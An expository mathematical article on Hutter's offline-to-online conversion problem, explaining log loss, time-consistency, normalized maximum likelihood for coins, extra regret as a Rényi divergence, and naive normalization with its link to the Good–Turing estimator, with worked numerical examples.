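# Regret between online predictors and offline estimators, and its meaning for universal induction

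## Offline estimators, online predictors and log loss

Sequence prediction is the task of assigning probabilities to the next symbol of a sequence given the symbols before it. Weather forecasting and data compression both involve this task, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction treats learning from experience in general as a case of it. An offline method assigns a single probability to a whole sequence of known length, while an online method assigns a probability to each next symbol as the sequence unfolds. Good offline methods are often easier to find, but real-time forecasting and compression need online ones. Marcus Hutter's *Offline to Online Conversion* (2014) posed the general problem of turning an offline method into an online one with little loss of accuracy. It showed that the loss can always be kept small in principle, but doing so can take a prohibitive amount of computation.

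### Joint probabilities and the chain rule

Start with a finite alphabet, which is a set of symbols such as {0, 1} or the letters of English, and write x_1…x_n for a sequence of n symbols from it. The joint probability q(x_1…x_n) is the probability of the whole sequence, for example the chance that three tosses of a coin come out 0, 0, 1 in that order. The next-symbol probability q(x_t | x_1…x_{t−1}) is the probability of the symbol at position t once the earlier ones are in. The chain rule links the two:

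q(x_1…x_n) = q(x_1) · q(x_2 | x_1) · … · q(x_n | x_1…x_{n−1})

Laplace's rule of succession, for example, assigns probability (k+1)/(n+2) to the next symbol being 0 after n binary symbols, k of them 0. For the sequence 000, it assigns the successive symbols probabilities 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, so the joint probability of the sequence is their product, 1/4.

Conversely, dividing the joint probability of x_1…x_t by that of x_1…x_{t−1} gives the next-symbol probability, provided that the probabilities of all one-symbol extensions of x_1…x_{t−1} sum to the probability of x_1…x_{t−1} itself. Offline estimators often don't meet this condition.

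### Time-consistency

An offline estimator (q_n) is a family of probability distributions, one for each length n, over whole sequences of that length. The probabilities q_5 assigns to sequences of length 5 sum to 1, as do those q_6 assigns to sequences of length 6, but the definition does not require q_5 and q_6 to be related. The estimator's horizon is the sequence length for which a statistician designed it.

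An online predictor q̃ gives probabilities for the next symbol that sum to 1 after every past sequence. By the chain rule, its joint probability for a sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives each symbol after the symbols before it.

Probabilities for different lengths are time-consistent when they agree in the following sense:

q(x_1…x_n) = sum over all symbols a of q(x_1…x_n a), with probability 1 for the empty sequence

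A binary sequence that begins with 00 continues as 000 or 001, so the probabilities of 000 and 001 should add up to the probability of 00.

Every online predictor satisfies this condition. Summing its joint probability over the last symbol leaves the earlier factors alone and multiplies them by 1. Conversely, take any time-consistent family and divide both sides of the equation by q(x_1…x_n). The ratios on the right now sum to 1, so they are proper predictions. (After a past of probability zero the ratio is undefined, and any prediction will do there.)

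Hutter adds a third equivalent, a single probability distribution over infinite sequences. The cylinder set of a finite string u is the set of all infinite sequences that start with u (Leike and Hutter, 2014, *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales*). Each of these sequences continues after u with exactly one symbol, so the cylinder set of u splits without overlap into the cylinder sets of its one-symbol extensions. Any distribution over infinite sequences therefore gives time-consistent probabilities for their finite beginnings. Conversely, if the numbers q̃(u) are time-consistent, an extension theorem from measure theory shows that exactly one distribution over infinite sequences gives each cylinder set the probability q̃(u).

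An online predictor is equivalent to a single distribution over infinite sequences, while an offline estimator is a family of distributions over finite sequences, one for each length, that may or may not be consistent with each other.

### Log loss and code length

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is zero if that probability was 1 and infinite if it was 0. Clarke and Chanda (2025), in *Online Prediction for Streaming Observational Data*, describe log loss as a payment in a game. The forecaster announces a distribution q, Nature produces an outcome y by any mechanism, random or not, and the forecaster pays Nature ln(1/q(y)).

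The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the losses along a sequence add up to minus the logarithm of the joint probability:

−ln q̃(x_1) − ln q̃(x_2 | x_1) − … − ln q̃(x_n | x_1…x_{n−1}) = −ln q̃(x_1…x_n)

For Laplace's rule on 000, the three losses are 0.693, 0.405 and 0.288. They total 1.386, or ln 4, which is the negative log of the joint probability 1/4. Because total log loss depends only on the joint probability, an offline estimator can be compared with an online predictor even though it makes no step-by-step forecasts. On a given sequence, the online predictor's total loss minus the offline estimator's is ln(q_n / q̃). Hutter's extra regret is the largest value of this difference over all sequences of length n.

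*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) gives several reasons for preferring log loss to other scoring rules. It is essentially the only score that rewards honest forecasts while depending only on the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Every prediction strategy also has a corresponding betting strategy that earns more as the log loss shrinks. For the field of minimum description length, which selects models by how well they compress data, the decisive reason is the link between log loss and code length.

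That link is the Kraft inequality. If no codeword in a binary code is the beginning of another, a decoder can tell where each one ends. For any such code, the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords is at most 1, and any list of lengths that meets this condition belongs to some such code. Every distribution q therefore has a code that uses −log₂ q(x) bits for the sequence x, up to rounding, so probable sequences get short codewords. A predictor with a low total log loss is therefore a good compressor.

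With natural logarithms log loss comes in nats, and with logarithms to base 2 it comes in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so turning nats into bits means dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693. (Hutter's paper multiplies by ln 2 when it converts extra regret into bits, which looks like a slip.)

### Where offline estimators come from

Many offline estimators start from a class of models and look for the one that fits best. The simplest version gives each sequence the highest probability that any model in the class assigns to it. These maxima sum to more than 1 except in trivial cases, because every sequence gets to pick its own favourite model, so a statistician has to rescale them. The result is normalized maximum likelihood (NML), which goes back to Yuri Shtarkov's work on data compression in 1987:

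NML(x) = m(x) / C_n, where m(x) is the highest probability of x under any model in the class and C_n is the sum of m over all sequences of length n

NML is the offline estimator with the smallest worst-case regret against the class, hence its standing in the field.

Offline estimators can also come from counting arguments. Hutter derives Laplace's rule by giving every possible set of symbol counts the same probability and dividing that probability equally among the sequences with those counts. For binary sequences of length 2, the number of 0s can be 0, 1 or 2, so 00 gets 1/3. At length 3, 000 gets 1/4 and 001 gets a third of 1/4, or 1/12. These two add up to 1/3, the probability of 00, as time-consistency requires. This estimator is time-consistent, so a forecaster can use its ratios directly. Hutter finds that more refined counting arguments, which also count how many symbols occur once,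 twice and so on, do not produce time-consistent estimators.

Offline estimators can also be built from code lengths. If a compressor encodes a sequence x in L(x) bits, then 2^(−L(x)), rescaled if necessary, is a probability for x. If the compressor reads the whole file before writing anything, these probabilities need not agree across lengths.

### NML for coins

The simplest useful example is the class of all coins, fair or biased, with independent tosses. If a sequence of length n contains k ones, the best-fitting coin produces a one with probability k/n.

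At length 2, the best-fitting coin for 00 or 11 produces that sequence with certainty. For 01 and 10, the best coin is fair and gives each sequence probability 1/4. The rescaling constant is therefore C_2 = 1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 5/2. Without rescaling, a code based on these probabilities would assign zero bits to both 00 and 11, and no decoder could tell them apart. Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014) make the general point in *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* that raw maximum likelihood violates the Kraft inequality. Dividing by 5/2 restores the inequality and adds log₂(5/2) ≈ 1.32 bits to the code length of every sequence.

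At length 3, the maximum probability is again 1 for 000 and 111. The best coin for each of the six mixed sequences gives it probability (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27. The constant is C_3 = 2 + 6 · 4/27 = 26/9, so 000 gets probability 9/26 and 001 gets 2/39.

| Beginning | NML at length 2 | Sum of its two extensions at length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.400 | 9/26 + 2/39 = 0.397 |
| 01 | 0.100 | 2/39 + 2/39 = 0.103 |

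The rows for 11 and 10 follow by symmetry. NML is therefore not time-consistent. This failure occurs at the earliest possible step, since the symmetry of 0 and 1 rules out a failure between lengths 1 and 2.

The gaps are small, but a forecaster cannot ignore them. Dividing length-3 probabilities by length-2 probabilities gives "predictions" that sum to 0.994 after 00 and 1.026 after 01, so neither set is a probability distribution.

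A forecaster who knows the horizon n can avoid this problem. As *Horizon-Independent Optimal Prediction with Log-Loss in Exponential Families* (Bartlett, Grünwald and colleagues, 2013) explains, the forecaster takes the NML distribution for length n and computes the probability of each shorter beginning by summing over all its continuations up to n. All the probabilities then come from one distribution, so their ratios are valid conditional probabilities, but these depend on n. After a first 0, a forecaster with horizon 2 gives another 0 probability 0.800, while one with horizon 3 gives it 0.795, even though both have seen the same data and use the same model class.

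Many applications have no stopping time to plug in. The data streams that Clarke and Chanda review, such as sensor readings and online purchases, have no meaningful end, and each forecast is due before the next outcome arrives.

Bartlett and colleagues proved that NML depends on the horizon in every one-parameter exponential family where it exists. These families are a broad group of standard models that includes the coin. They also found three types of family (the Gaussian, the gamma and the less common Tweedie 3/2) in which a variant of NML that conditions on a few initial observations does not depend on the horizon. Plain NML does not exist for those three because the constant C_n is infinite.

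Summing over continuations also takes a lot of computation. Arithmetic coding, the standard method for compressing a sequence symbol by symbol, needs the next-symbol probabilities at each step. Barron and colleagues note that computing them directly from NML requires sums of up to |X|^(n−1) terms, where |X| is the alphabet size and n is the sequence length. For 100 binary symbols that is 2^99, or about 6 · 10^29. Fast methods exist for some special models, but the problem remains intractable for most.

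Fitting the best coin to the past tosses and using it to predict the next one gives a bad online predictor. After a single 0, the best-fitting coin assigns probability 0 to a 1, so the log loss is infinite if a 1 comes next. Grünwald and Roos advise smoothing the fit, for instance by assigning probability (k + 1/2)/(n + 1) to a 1 after k ones in n tosses. The smoothed rule is sound, but it is a new predictor and no longer NML.

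### Mixtures and dominance

A mixture is a weighted average of distributions, with positive weights that sum to at most 1. If the weights sum to exactly 1 and don't depend on n, a mixture of time-consistent distributions is time-consistent, because averaging preserves the sums.

One distribution dominates another if, for some fixed c > 0, it assigns every sequence at least c times the probability that the other does. Its log loss is then at most ln(1/c) nats higher on any sequence. A mixture dominates each of its components, with c equal to that component's weight, because the other terms in the average are never negative.

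NML for coins violates the requirement that the weights stay the same. Barron and colleagues proved that at each length n it equals a weighted combination of n + 1 coins, if one allows negative weights and lets the weights change with n. At lengths 2 and 3, three coins are enough (one that always shows 0, a fair one, and one that always shows 1), and no weight is negative. Their weights are 0.300, 0.400 and 0.300 at length 2, and 0.295, 0.410 and 0.295 at length 3. Either mixture would make a good online predictor if a forecaster kept to it, so the inconsistency comes entirely from switching between them.

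## What the regret measures

A forecaster who wants NML's accuracy at every length still has to settle on one online predictor, and on some sequences that predictor's log loss will exceed NML's. For any offline estimator, Hutter's extra regret is the largest such excess:

R_n = max over all sequences x_1…x_n of ln( q_n(x_1…x_n) / q̃(x_1…x_n) )

For example, the offline estimator could be NML for coin flips and the online predictor Laplace's rule. At length 2, NML gives 00 and 11 probability 0.4 each and Laplace's rule gives them 1/3 each, a ratio of 1.2. NML gives 01 and 10 probability 0.1 each and Laplace's rule gives them 1/6 each, a ratio of 0.6. The regret is the logarithm of the largest ratio, so R_2 = ln 1.2 = 0.182 nats. At length 3, the largest ratio is (9/26)/(1/4) = 18/13, so R_3 = ln(18/13) = 0.325 nats.

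The regret measures only how much worse the online predictor does than the offline estimator. On the sequence 01, Laplace's rule has a log loss 0.511 nats lower than NML's, but this does not reduce R_2.

### Why extra regret is never negative

Both q_n and q̃ assign a total probability of 1 to the sequences of length n, so q̃ cannot be larger than q_n on every sequence. The ratio q_n/q̃ is therefore at least 1 on some sequence, and its largest logarithm is at least 0. If that largest logarithm is exactly 0, q_n never exceeds q̃, and since their totals are equal, the two distributions must agree on every sequence of length n. An online predictor can therefore have zero extra regret at all lengths only if the offline estimator was already time-consistent.

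In information theory, R_n is the Rényi divergence of order infinity. Rényi divergences measure how far one distribution lies from another, and the order controls how heavily large probability ratios count. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves that every divergence of positive order has the property just derived. It also shows that at order infinity the maximum ratio is the same over events (sets of sequences) as over single sequences. So no event about the first n symbols is more than e^(R_n) times as probable offline as online.

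This gives a quick way to find lower bounds. NML at length 3 gives the event "the sequence starts with 01" probability 0.1026. A predictor that matches NML at length 2 gives the same event probability 0.1. Its extra regret at length 3 is at least ln 1.026, or 0.025 nats, however it predicts the third symbol.

### What a small R_n guarantees

Suppose that a source μ generates the data. For any distribution p over sequences of length n, write R_n(p‖μ) for the largest value of ln(μ/p), which is p's worst-case regret against the source. On every sequence,

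ln(μ/q̃) = ln(μ/q_n) + ln(q_n/q̃)

The last term is at most R_n. Taking the maximum over sequences on both sides gives Hutter's inequality:

R_n(q̃‖μ) ≤ R_n(q_n‖μ) + R_n

R_n does not depend on μ, so a guarantee proved for the offline estimator also holds for the online predictor once R_n is added to the bound. Averaging the same identity under μ, instead of taking maxima, shows that the expected regret against the source also rises by at most R_n.

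The inequality can be far from tight. Let μ be a fair coin and n = 2. NML has a worst-case regret against μ of ln(0.25/0.1) = 0.916 nats, and Laplace's rule has one of ln(0.25/0.167) = 0.405 nats. Switching from NML to Laplace's rule, which is online, therefore lowers the regret by 0.511 nats, although the inequality allows it to rise by up to 0.182 nats.

The sum is exact in one important case, where a class of models replaces the single source and NML for that class is the offline estimator. Bondaschi and Gastpar (2022) prove in *Alpha-NML Universal Predictors* that the worst-case regret of any predictor against the class equals NML's regret plus the predictor's extra regret over NML. This holds because NML has the same regret, ln C_n, on every sequence, so the maximum acts only on the second term. For Laplace's rule on coin sequences of length 2, the two terms are ln(5/2) = 0.916 and 0.182,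 which add up to ln 3 = 1.099, the rule's regret on 00.

The online code for a sequence is at most R_n / ln 2 bits longer than the offline code, up to rounding. For example, if the largest ratio is 2, the online code needs at most one extra bit.

### Two trivial benchmarks

The uniform predictor gives every symbol probability 1/|X|, regardless of the preceding symbols. Its joint probability is |X|^(−n) and q_n can't exceed 1, so its extra regret is at most n ln|X|. The regret reaches this bound when the offline estimator puts all its probability on a single sequence. Coding with the uniform predictor amounts to sending a file uncompressed and requires no knowledge of q_n, so a guarantee close to n ln|X| is little or no improvement on it.

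The other benchmark has zero regret only at one chosen length s. It gets the probabilities of shorter sequences by marginalizing q_s, that is, summing over their continuations to length s, as a forecaster with a known horizon does for NML. Beyond s, it multiplies q_s by the predictions of any online rule, such as the uniform one. The result is time-consistent and agrees with q_s at length s, so R_s = 0.

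This construction works for every s, so the minimum of R_n at any single n is always zero, and the q̃ that achieves it may have a large regret at other lengths. For example, take the predictor that follows the NML for coins with s = 2 and predicts uniformly afterwards. It has zero extra regret at length 2. On a run of 100 zeros, it gives every symbol after the first two probability 1/2, and its extra regret over the length-100 NML is about 66.3 nats. The uniform predictor, which has zero extra regret only at length 1, is only slightly worse, at 66.7 nats.

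Minimizing the limit of R_n as n → ∞ also fails, for several reasons that Hutter lists. The limit may not exist or may be infinite. If it exists, the predictor that minimizes it may perform badly at every length that occurs in practice, or may be impossible to find or compute. A sensible goal is a slowly growing bound on R_n that holds for every n. Hutter's mixture over horizons achieves this, with R_n ≤ 2 ln(n+2).

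### Constant, logarithmic and linear regret

R_n is the total extra loss over the whole sequence, so the average extra loss per symbol depends on how fast R_n grows. If R_n stays below a constant, the average goes to zero as the sequence gets longer. This happens, for example, when the estimator is already time-consistent and the forecaster uses a mixture that gives the estimator weight 1/8. The mixture then assigns every sequence at least 1/8 of the probability the estimator assigns it, so the extra loss never exceeds ln 8 nats, or 3 bits.

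The regret per symbol goes to zero if R_n grows logarithmically, but not if it grows linearly. The table gives binary examples in bits. Its logarithmic row is the bound for Hutter's mixture, and its linear row comes from his simplest example of a failed conversion.

| Extra regret in nats | Total bits, n = 100 | Bits per symbol | Total bits, n = 10,000 | Bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln 8 | 3 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.0003 |
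| 2 ln(n+2) | 13.3 | 0.133 | 26.6 | 0.0027 |
| (n/2) ln 2 | 50 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| n ln 2 (uniform predictor) | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |

In the logarithmic row, the ratio of probabilities can be large over a whole sequence but small per symbol. At n = 100, the offline estimator may give the whole sequence 10,404 times as much probability as the online predictor does. This is a factor of about 1.097 per symbol (the hundredth root of 10,404), and at n = 10,000 the factor per symbol falls to about 1.002. In the linear row, it stays at √2, or about 1.414, for every n.

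The regret need not be spread evenly across symbols, though. A predictor could match the estimator on 99 symbols, give the remaining one a probability of 1/10,404 where the estimator was practically certain of it, and still stay within the logarithmic bound. The average regret per symbol can therefore approach zero even if a rare forecast is very bad, which matters to anyone who has to act on each forecast separately.

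### Worst case and expectation

Extra regret depends only on the sequence where q_n/q̃ is largest. The natural alternative is to average ln(q_n/q̃) over all sequences, weighted by q_n, which gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q_n from q̃ (the Rényi divergence of order 1). For NML and Laplace's rule at length 2, the divergence is 0.8 · 0.182 − 0.2 · 0.511 = 0.044 nats, about a quarter of R_2.

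The divergence is never larger than R_n, because an average can't exceed a maximum. Van Erven and Harremoës show that, when R_n is finite, the two are equal only if conditioning q̃ on some event gives q_n. In the extreme case, the estimator puts all its probability on one sequence. The uniform predictor's divergence and regret are then both n ln|X|, because there is only one sequence to average over.

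In other cases, the extra regret can be far larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose that q_n gives some sequence a probability of one in a million, that q̃ gives it e^(−100) times as much, and that the two nearly agree on everything else. The extra regret is then 100 nats, or 144 bits, while the divergence is about 0.0001 nats.

Which number a forecaster should care about depends on how far they trust q_n. The worst case ignores how probable the bad sequence is. If the estimator is right, the forecaster will lose those 100 nats only about once in a million trials, so a conversion with a very large R_n may still be good enough. The expectation weights each sequence by the estimator's own probabilities. If the real source produces the neglected sequence every time, the forecaster loses the extra 100 nats every time, while the divergence is still 0.0001. Offline estimators are often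 wrong about their data, which is much of the reason for comparing them with whole classes of models, so the worst case is the safer quantity to bound. It is also harder to bound, and Hutter suggests expected regret as a weaker goal where the worst case is too hard.

Bondaschi and Gastpar describe a compromise based on the Rényi orders between 1 and infinity. For a positive number λ, it is

(1/λ) · ln of the q_n-weighted average of exp(λ · ln(q_n/q̃))

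The exponential gives extra weight to sequences with large regret, and this weight increases with λ. The formula approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence as λ shrinks to 0 and R_n as λ grows. With λ = 1, it gives 0.077 nats for Laplace's rule against NML at length 2, between the divergence of 0.044 and the R_n of 0.182. In the one-in-a-million example, λ = 1 already gives 86 nats, so even a mild penalty reveals the hidden sequence.

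### Regret against what?

The word "regret" on its own can refer to several different comparisons. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses it for the loss of one predictor minus that of another on a given sequence, and extra regret is the largest such difference when the comparator is the offline estimator. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses it for the additional bits a code needs compared with the best model in hindsight, which is regret against a class. The comparator can also be the source that generated the data.

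The sequence 01 shows how these differ. The forecaster uses Laplace's rule, which gives 01 probability 1/6, and the true source is a coin that shows 0 with probability 3/4. Regrets in the table are in nats.

| Comparator | Its probability for 01 | Regret on 01 | Largest regret at length 2 | Average under the true coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NML at length 2 | 0.100 | −0.511 | 0.182 | −0.078 |
| Best coin in hindsight | 0.250 | 0.405 | 1.099 | 0.839 |
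| True coin | 0.188 | 0.118 | 0.523 | 0.234 |

The largest value in the first row is the extra regret R_2. The average in that row is negative because the true coin produces mixed sequences 37.5% of the time, but NML assigns them a probability of only 20%, and Laplace's rule does better on them. In the last row, the comparator is the true coin, which also supplies the weights. The average is therefore the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true coin from Laplace's rule, which cannot be negative.

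If the source belongs to the class, regret against the class is at least as large as regret against the source on every sequence, because the best model in hindsight gives the data at least as much probability as the source does. If the source lies outside the class, regret against the source can be larger. For example, a source that always alternates 0101… gives 01 probability 1, so on 01 Laplace's rule has a regret of ln 6 = 1.792 against the source but only 0.405 against the best coin.

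Regret against a class can be negative. A forecaster who is certain the bits will alternate, starting with 0, beats every coin on 01 by at least ln 4 but has infinite regret on 00. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives this unevenness as the reason for judging a predictor by its maximum regret over sequences.

Fogel and Feder (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*, sort the literature by what it assumes about the data. In the realizable setting some model in the class generates them. In the misspecified setting the source may lie outside the class, and the target is the model closest to it. The individual setting has no source at all, only a fixed sequence and the model that fits it best. (These settings concern a forecaster who starts without data. Bondaschi and Gastpar (2026), in *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing*,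 also define a batch regret for predictors that have first seen a set of training sequences.)

Weaker assumptions about the source raise the lowest regret that a predictor can guarantee. For two tosses of an unknown coin, the lowest average regret it can guarantee is 0.754 nats if the source really is a coin. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) proves that if the source can be any distribution, this value becomes ln C_n, exactly the worst-case regret for individual sequences, which is 0.916 nats for two tosses. Averaging over a source lowers the regret a predictor can guarantee only to the extent that the predictor can rule out some sources.

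## Naive normalization: when the regret is linear and when it stays small

The simplest way to turn an offline estimator into an online predictor is to take ratios of its probabilities and rescale them so that they sum to 1. Hutter calls this naive normalization and credits it to a 1978 paper by Solomonoff. It needs only one evaluation of the estimator for each possible next symbol, so it's practical whenever the alphabet is small and the estimator is fast. It adds almost no regret for some estimators, but for others the extra regret grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

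### The normalizer

Suppose that a forecaster has seen x_1…x_{t−1} and needs a probability for each possible next symbol a. The forecaster starts by dividing the estimator's probability for each one-symbol extension by its probability for the past:

ratio(a) = q_t(x_1…x_{t−1} a) / q_{t−1}(x_1…x_{t−1})

If the estimator is not time-consistent, these ratios don't always sum to 1. Their sum is the normalizer:

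N(x_1…x_{t−1}) = sum over all symbols a of ratio(a)

Dividing each ratio by N gives probabilities that do sum to 1, and these are the online predictions.

Multiplying the predictions along a sequence shows what the division costs. In the product of the ratios, each numerator cancels the next denominator, and only q_n(x_1…x_n) remains. The normalizers stay in the denominator:

q̃(x_1…x_n) = q_n(x_1…x_n) / [ N(empty) · N(x_1) · … · N(x_1…x_{n−1}) ]

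The extra log loss on a sequence is therefore the sum of ln N over its successive pasts, and the extra regret is the largest such sum:

R_n = max over all sequences x_1…x_n of [ ln N(empty) + ln N(x_1) + … + ln N(x_1…x_{n−1}) ]

A forecaster already computes N at every step, so it can sum ln N to get the online predictor's exact regret relative to the offline estimator on the data so far.

The normalizer N is the factor by which the probability of the past changes when the horizon grows by one symbol. Its numerator is the probability of the past according to the estimator for length t, and its denominator is the probability of the same past according to the estimator for length t−1. Values above 1 increase the online predictor's regret, and values below 1 reduce it.

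The average of N over all pasts of length t−1, weighted by q_{t−1}, is 1 if the estimator gives no past probability zero. This is because the weights cancel the denominators in N, leaving the sum of q_t over all sequences of length t, which is 1. So if N falls below 1 after one past, it must exceed 1 after another, where normalization increases the regret.

The regret stays small when NML for coins is normalized. N is 155/156 after 00 or 11 and 40/39 after 01 or 10. NML gives these two groups of pasts total probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the average of N is 0.8 · 155/156 + 0.2 · 40/39 = 1. N equals 1 after shorter pasts, so R_3 = ln(40/39), or 0.025 nats, which equals the earlier lower bound. The regret rises to 0.043 nats at length 4, and a calculation with Stirling's formula shows that it stays below 0.39 nats at every length. Normalization also removes the need to compute C_n, which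 cancels because it is the same for every next symbol. After 00, the forecaster only has to compare the best coin's probability for 000, which is 1, with its probability for 001, which is 4/27. The prediction for another 0 is then 27/31, or 0.871.

When the worst sequence is hard to find, we can bound R_n from above by summing the largest value of ln N at each position, even if no single sequence produces all of these values. This bound is good in some cases and useless in others.

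### Two alternating coins

Hutter's simplest example of a bad conversion uses two biased coins. The offline estimator q_n treats all n symbols as tosses of a coin that shows 1 with probability 2/3 when n is even and 1/3 when n is odd. Each q_n is a valid distribution, but the distributions for neighbouring lengths are inconsistent with each other.

If the first symbol is 1, the estimator at length 1 gives it probability 1/3. At length 2, the estimator gives 11 probability 4/9 and 10 probability 2/9. Dividing these by 1/3 gives the ratios 4/3 and 2/3, which sum to N = 2. Dividing the ratios by N then gives probability 2/3 that the second symbol is 1 and 1/3 that it is 0. At every position, the earlier symbols contribute the same factor to both ratios, and dividing by N removes it. The normalized predictor therefore gives 1 a probability of 2/3 at even positions and 1/3 at odd positions, whatever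 the earlier symbols are.

On a run of ones, the normalizers swing more and more widely:

| Position | Past | N | Product of N so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 111 | 8 | 4 |

At length 4, the estimator gives 1111 probability (2/3)^4 = 16/81, while the predictor gives it 1/3 · 2/3 · 1/3 · 2/3 = 4/81. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, which is the product of the normalizers.

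For even n, the estimator uses the 2/3 coin throughout. The predictor agrees with it at even positions and uses the wrong coin at the n/2 odd ones. If an odd position holds a 1, the estimator gives it twice the predictor's probability, and if it holds a 0, half. The worst sequences have a 1 at every odd position, and each of these ones costs ln 2. For odd n, the roles reverse, and the worst sequences have a 0 at each of the (n−1)/2 even positions. In both cases

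R_n = ⌊n/2⌋ ln 2

where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. At n = 100 the regret is 50 bits. The uniform predictor has an extra regret of only 100 · log₂(4/3) = 41.5 bits, so here normalization is worse than throwing the estimator away. Averaging doesn't rescue it either. If the 2/3 coin really does produce the data, the predictor loses a third of a bit on average at each odd position, or 16.7 bits over 100 symbols.

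An equal mixture of the two coins avoids the problem. Each coin has weight 1/2, so the mixture loses at most 1 bit at any length. After 1111, the evidence favours the 2/3 coin by 16 to 1, and the mixture gives another 1 a probability of 11/17, or about 0.647. The normalized predictor gives it 1/3, because position 5 is odd.

The same example shows how loose the position-by-position bound can be. The largest possible N at position t is 2^(t−1), which a run of ones produces at even positions and a run of zeros at odd ones. Summing the logarithms of these maxima gives a bound of 4,950 bits at n = 100, while the true regret is 50 bits.

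### From Laplace's rule to Good–Turing

Hutter calls the alternating coins example artificial. His more serious example comes from a method for building estimators by counting. The method sorts the sequences of length n into G groups, gives each group probability 1/G, and divides that equally among the sequences in the group. Each sequence gets at least 1/G of the probability it would have if all sequences were equally likely, and a sequence in a small group can get far more than that uniform probability. Compared with the uniform distribution, the method therefore loses at most ln G nats and can gain many.

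Grouping sequences by their symbol counts gives Laplace's rule, as in the earlier binary example. For the general case, write d for the size of the alphabet and n_i for the number of times symbol i occurs. There are (n+d−1)! / (n! (d−1)!) possible lists of counts, and n! / (n_1! … n_d!) sequences share each list, so

q_n(x_1…x_n) = [ n! (d−1)! / (n+d−1)! ] · [ n_1! … n_d! / n! ]

This is a double uniform estimator, uniform over the counts and then over the orderings. The two factors n! cancel, so appending symbol i only changes n_i! to (n_i+1)! and (n+d−1)! to (n+d)!. The ratio is therefore (n_i+1)/(n+d), which is Laplace's rule for d symbols. The numerators sum to n+d over all symbols, so N = 1 after every past. Ristad (1995) points out in *A Natural Law of Succession* that the plain and normalized ratios give the same rule for this estimator.

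The triple uniform estimator adds a layer. It first asks how many symbols occur once, how many twice, and so on, without asking which ones. Let f_r be the number of symbols that occur exactly r times, and call the list f_0, f_1, f_2, … the profile. A profile amounts to a way of writing n as a sum of positive whole numbers without regard to order. For n = 4 there are five (4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1). Write Part(n) for the number of these sums. The estimator gives each profile probability 1/Part(n), shares that equally among the ways of assigning actual symbols to the profile, and shares the result equally among the orderings:

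q_n(x_1…x_n) = [ 1 / Part(n) ] · [ f_0! f_1! … f_n! / d! ] · [ n_1! … n_d! / n! ]

(If n is larger than d, Part(n) should count only sums with at most d terms. Hutter's formula leaves this out, but the correction has no effect on the normalized predictions.)

Now append a symbol that has occurred r times so far. It moves from the group of symbols with count r to the group with count r+1, which changes f_r! and f_{r+1}! in the formula. The ratio of the new probability to the old is

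[ (r+1)/(n+1) ] · [ (f_{r+1}+1) / f_r ] · [ Part(n) / Part(n+1) ]

The first factor is close to the symbol's observed frequency, r/n. The second corrects it by comparing the number of symbols seen r+1 times with the number seen r times. If many words in a text have occurred once and few twice, most words seen once are unlikely to come up again soon, and the correction lowers their probability. The last factor is the same for every next symbol, so normalization removes it.

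Normalizing the triple uniform estimator gives almost exactly the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing suggested to his fellow codebreaker I. J. Good in 1941 and Good published in 1953. Good–Turing gives a symbol seen r times a probability of (r+1)/n · f_{r+1}/f_r. The only difference is that the normalized triple uniform version has f_{r+1} + 1 in place of f_{r+1}. Hutter considers this the simplest and least heuristic derivation of the Good–Turing estimator, since earlier ones often assume something close to the result.

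The inconsistency appears even with only three symbols. At length 2, the triple uniform estimator assigns probability 1/6 to 11 and 1/12 to 12. At length 3, it assigns 1/9 to 111, 1/54 to 112 and each of its reorderings, and 1/18 to 123 and each of its reorderings.

| Past | N | Prediction for 1 | Prediction for 2 | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | (1/9 + 1/54 + 1/54) / (1/6) = 8/9 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
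| 12 | (1/54 + 1/54 + 1/18) / (1/12) = 10/9 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

The offline probability of a sequence depends only on its counts, so 112 and 121 have the same probability, 1/54. Normalization breaks this symmetry, giving 112 an online probability of 1/6 · 1/8 = 1/48 and 121 an online probability of 1/12 · 1/5 = 1/60. An ordering whose pasts have large normalizers loses probability to the others, and the ordering that loses the most determines the regret.

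### Why the normalizer approaches 2

Hutter proves that normalizing the triple uniform estimator gives an extra regret of n ln 2 ± O(√n) when the alphabet is infinite. The worst sequence is 1223334444…, where each number k appears k times. About √(2n) symbols are enough for the result, because the sequence uses only that many in its first n terms.

To see where the ln 2 comes from, set aside the Part factors for a moment. There are f_r symbols with count r, and each contributes (r+1)(f_{r+1}+1)/f_r to the sum of the ratios, apart from the common factor 1/(n+1). The f_r cancels, so the normalizer is

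[ 1/(n+1) ] · sum over every r with f_r > 0 of [ (r+1) f_{r+1} + (r+1) ]

The terms (r+1) f_{r+1} sum to at most n, because they count the occurrences of symbols with count r+1, and the sequence has length n. The terms r+1 sum to at most n plus the number of different counts that occur. That number is at most √(2n) + 1, since the counts 0, 1, …, k require a sequence of length at least k(k+1)/2. The normalizer is therefore at most about 2.

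It gets close to 2 when both sums are nearly equal to n. The first sum requires that whenever a count occurs, the next lower count occurs too. The second requires that nearly every count belong to a single symbol, since a count shared by many symbols enters that sum only once. After 1223334444, one symbol has occurred once, one twice, one three times and one four times, so both conditions hold. In effect, the formula counts each symbol's share of the data twice, once through the Good–Turing correction and once through the added 1.

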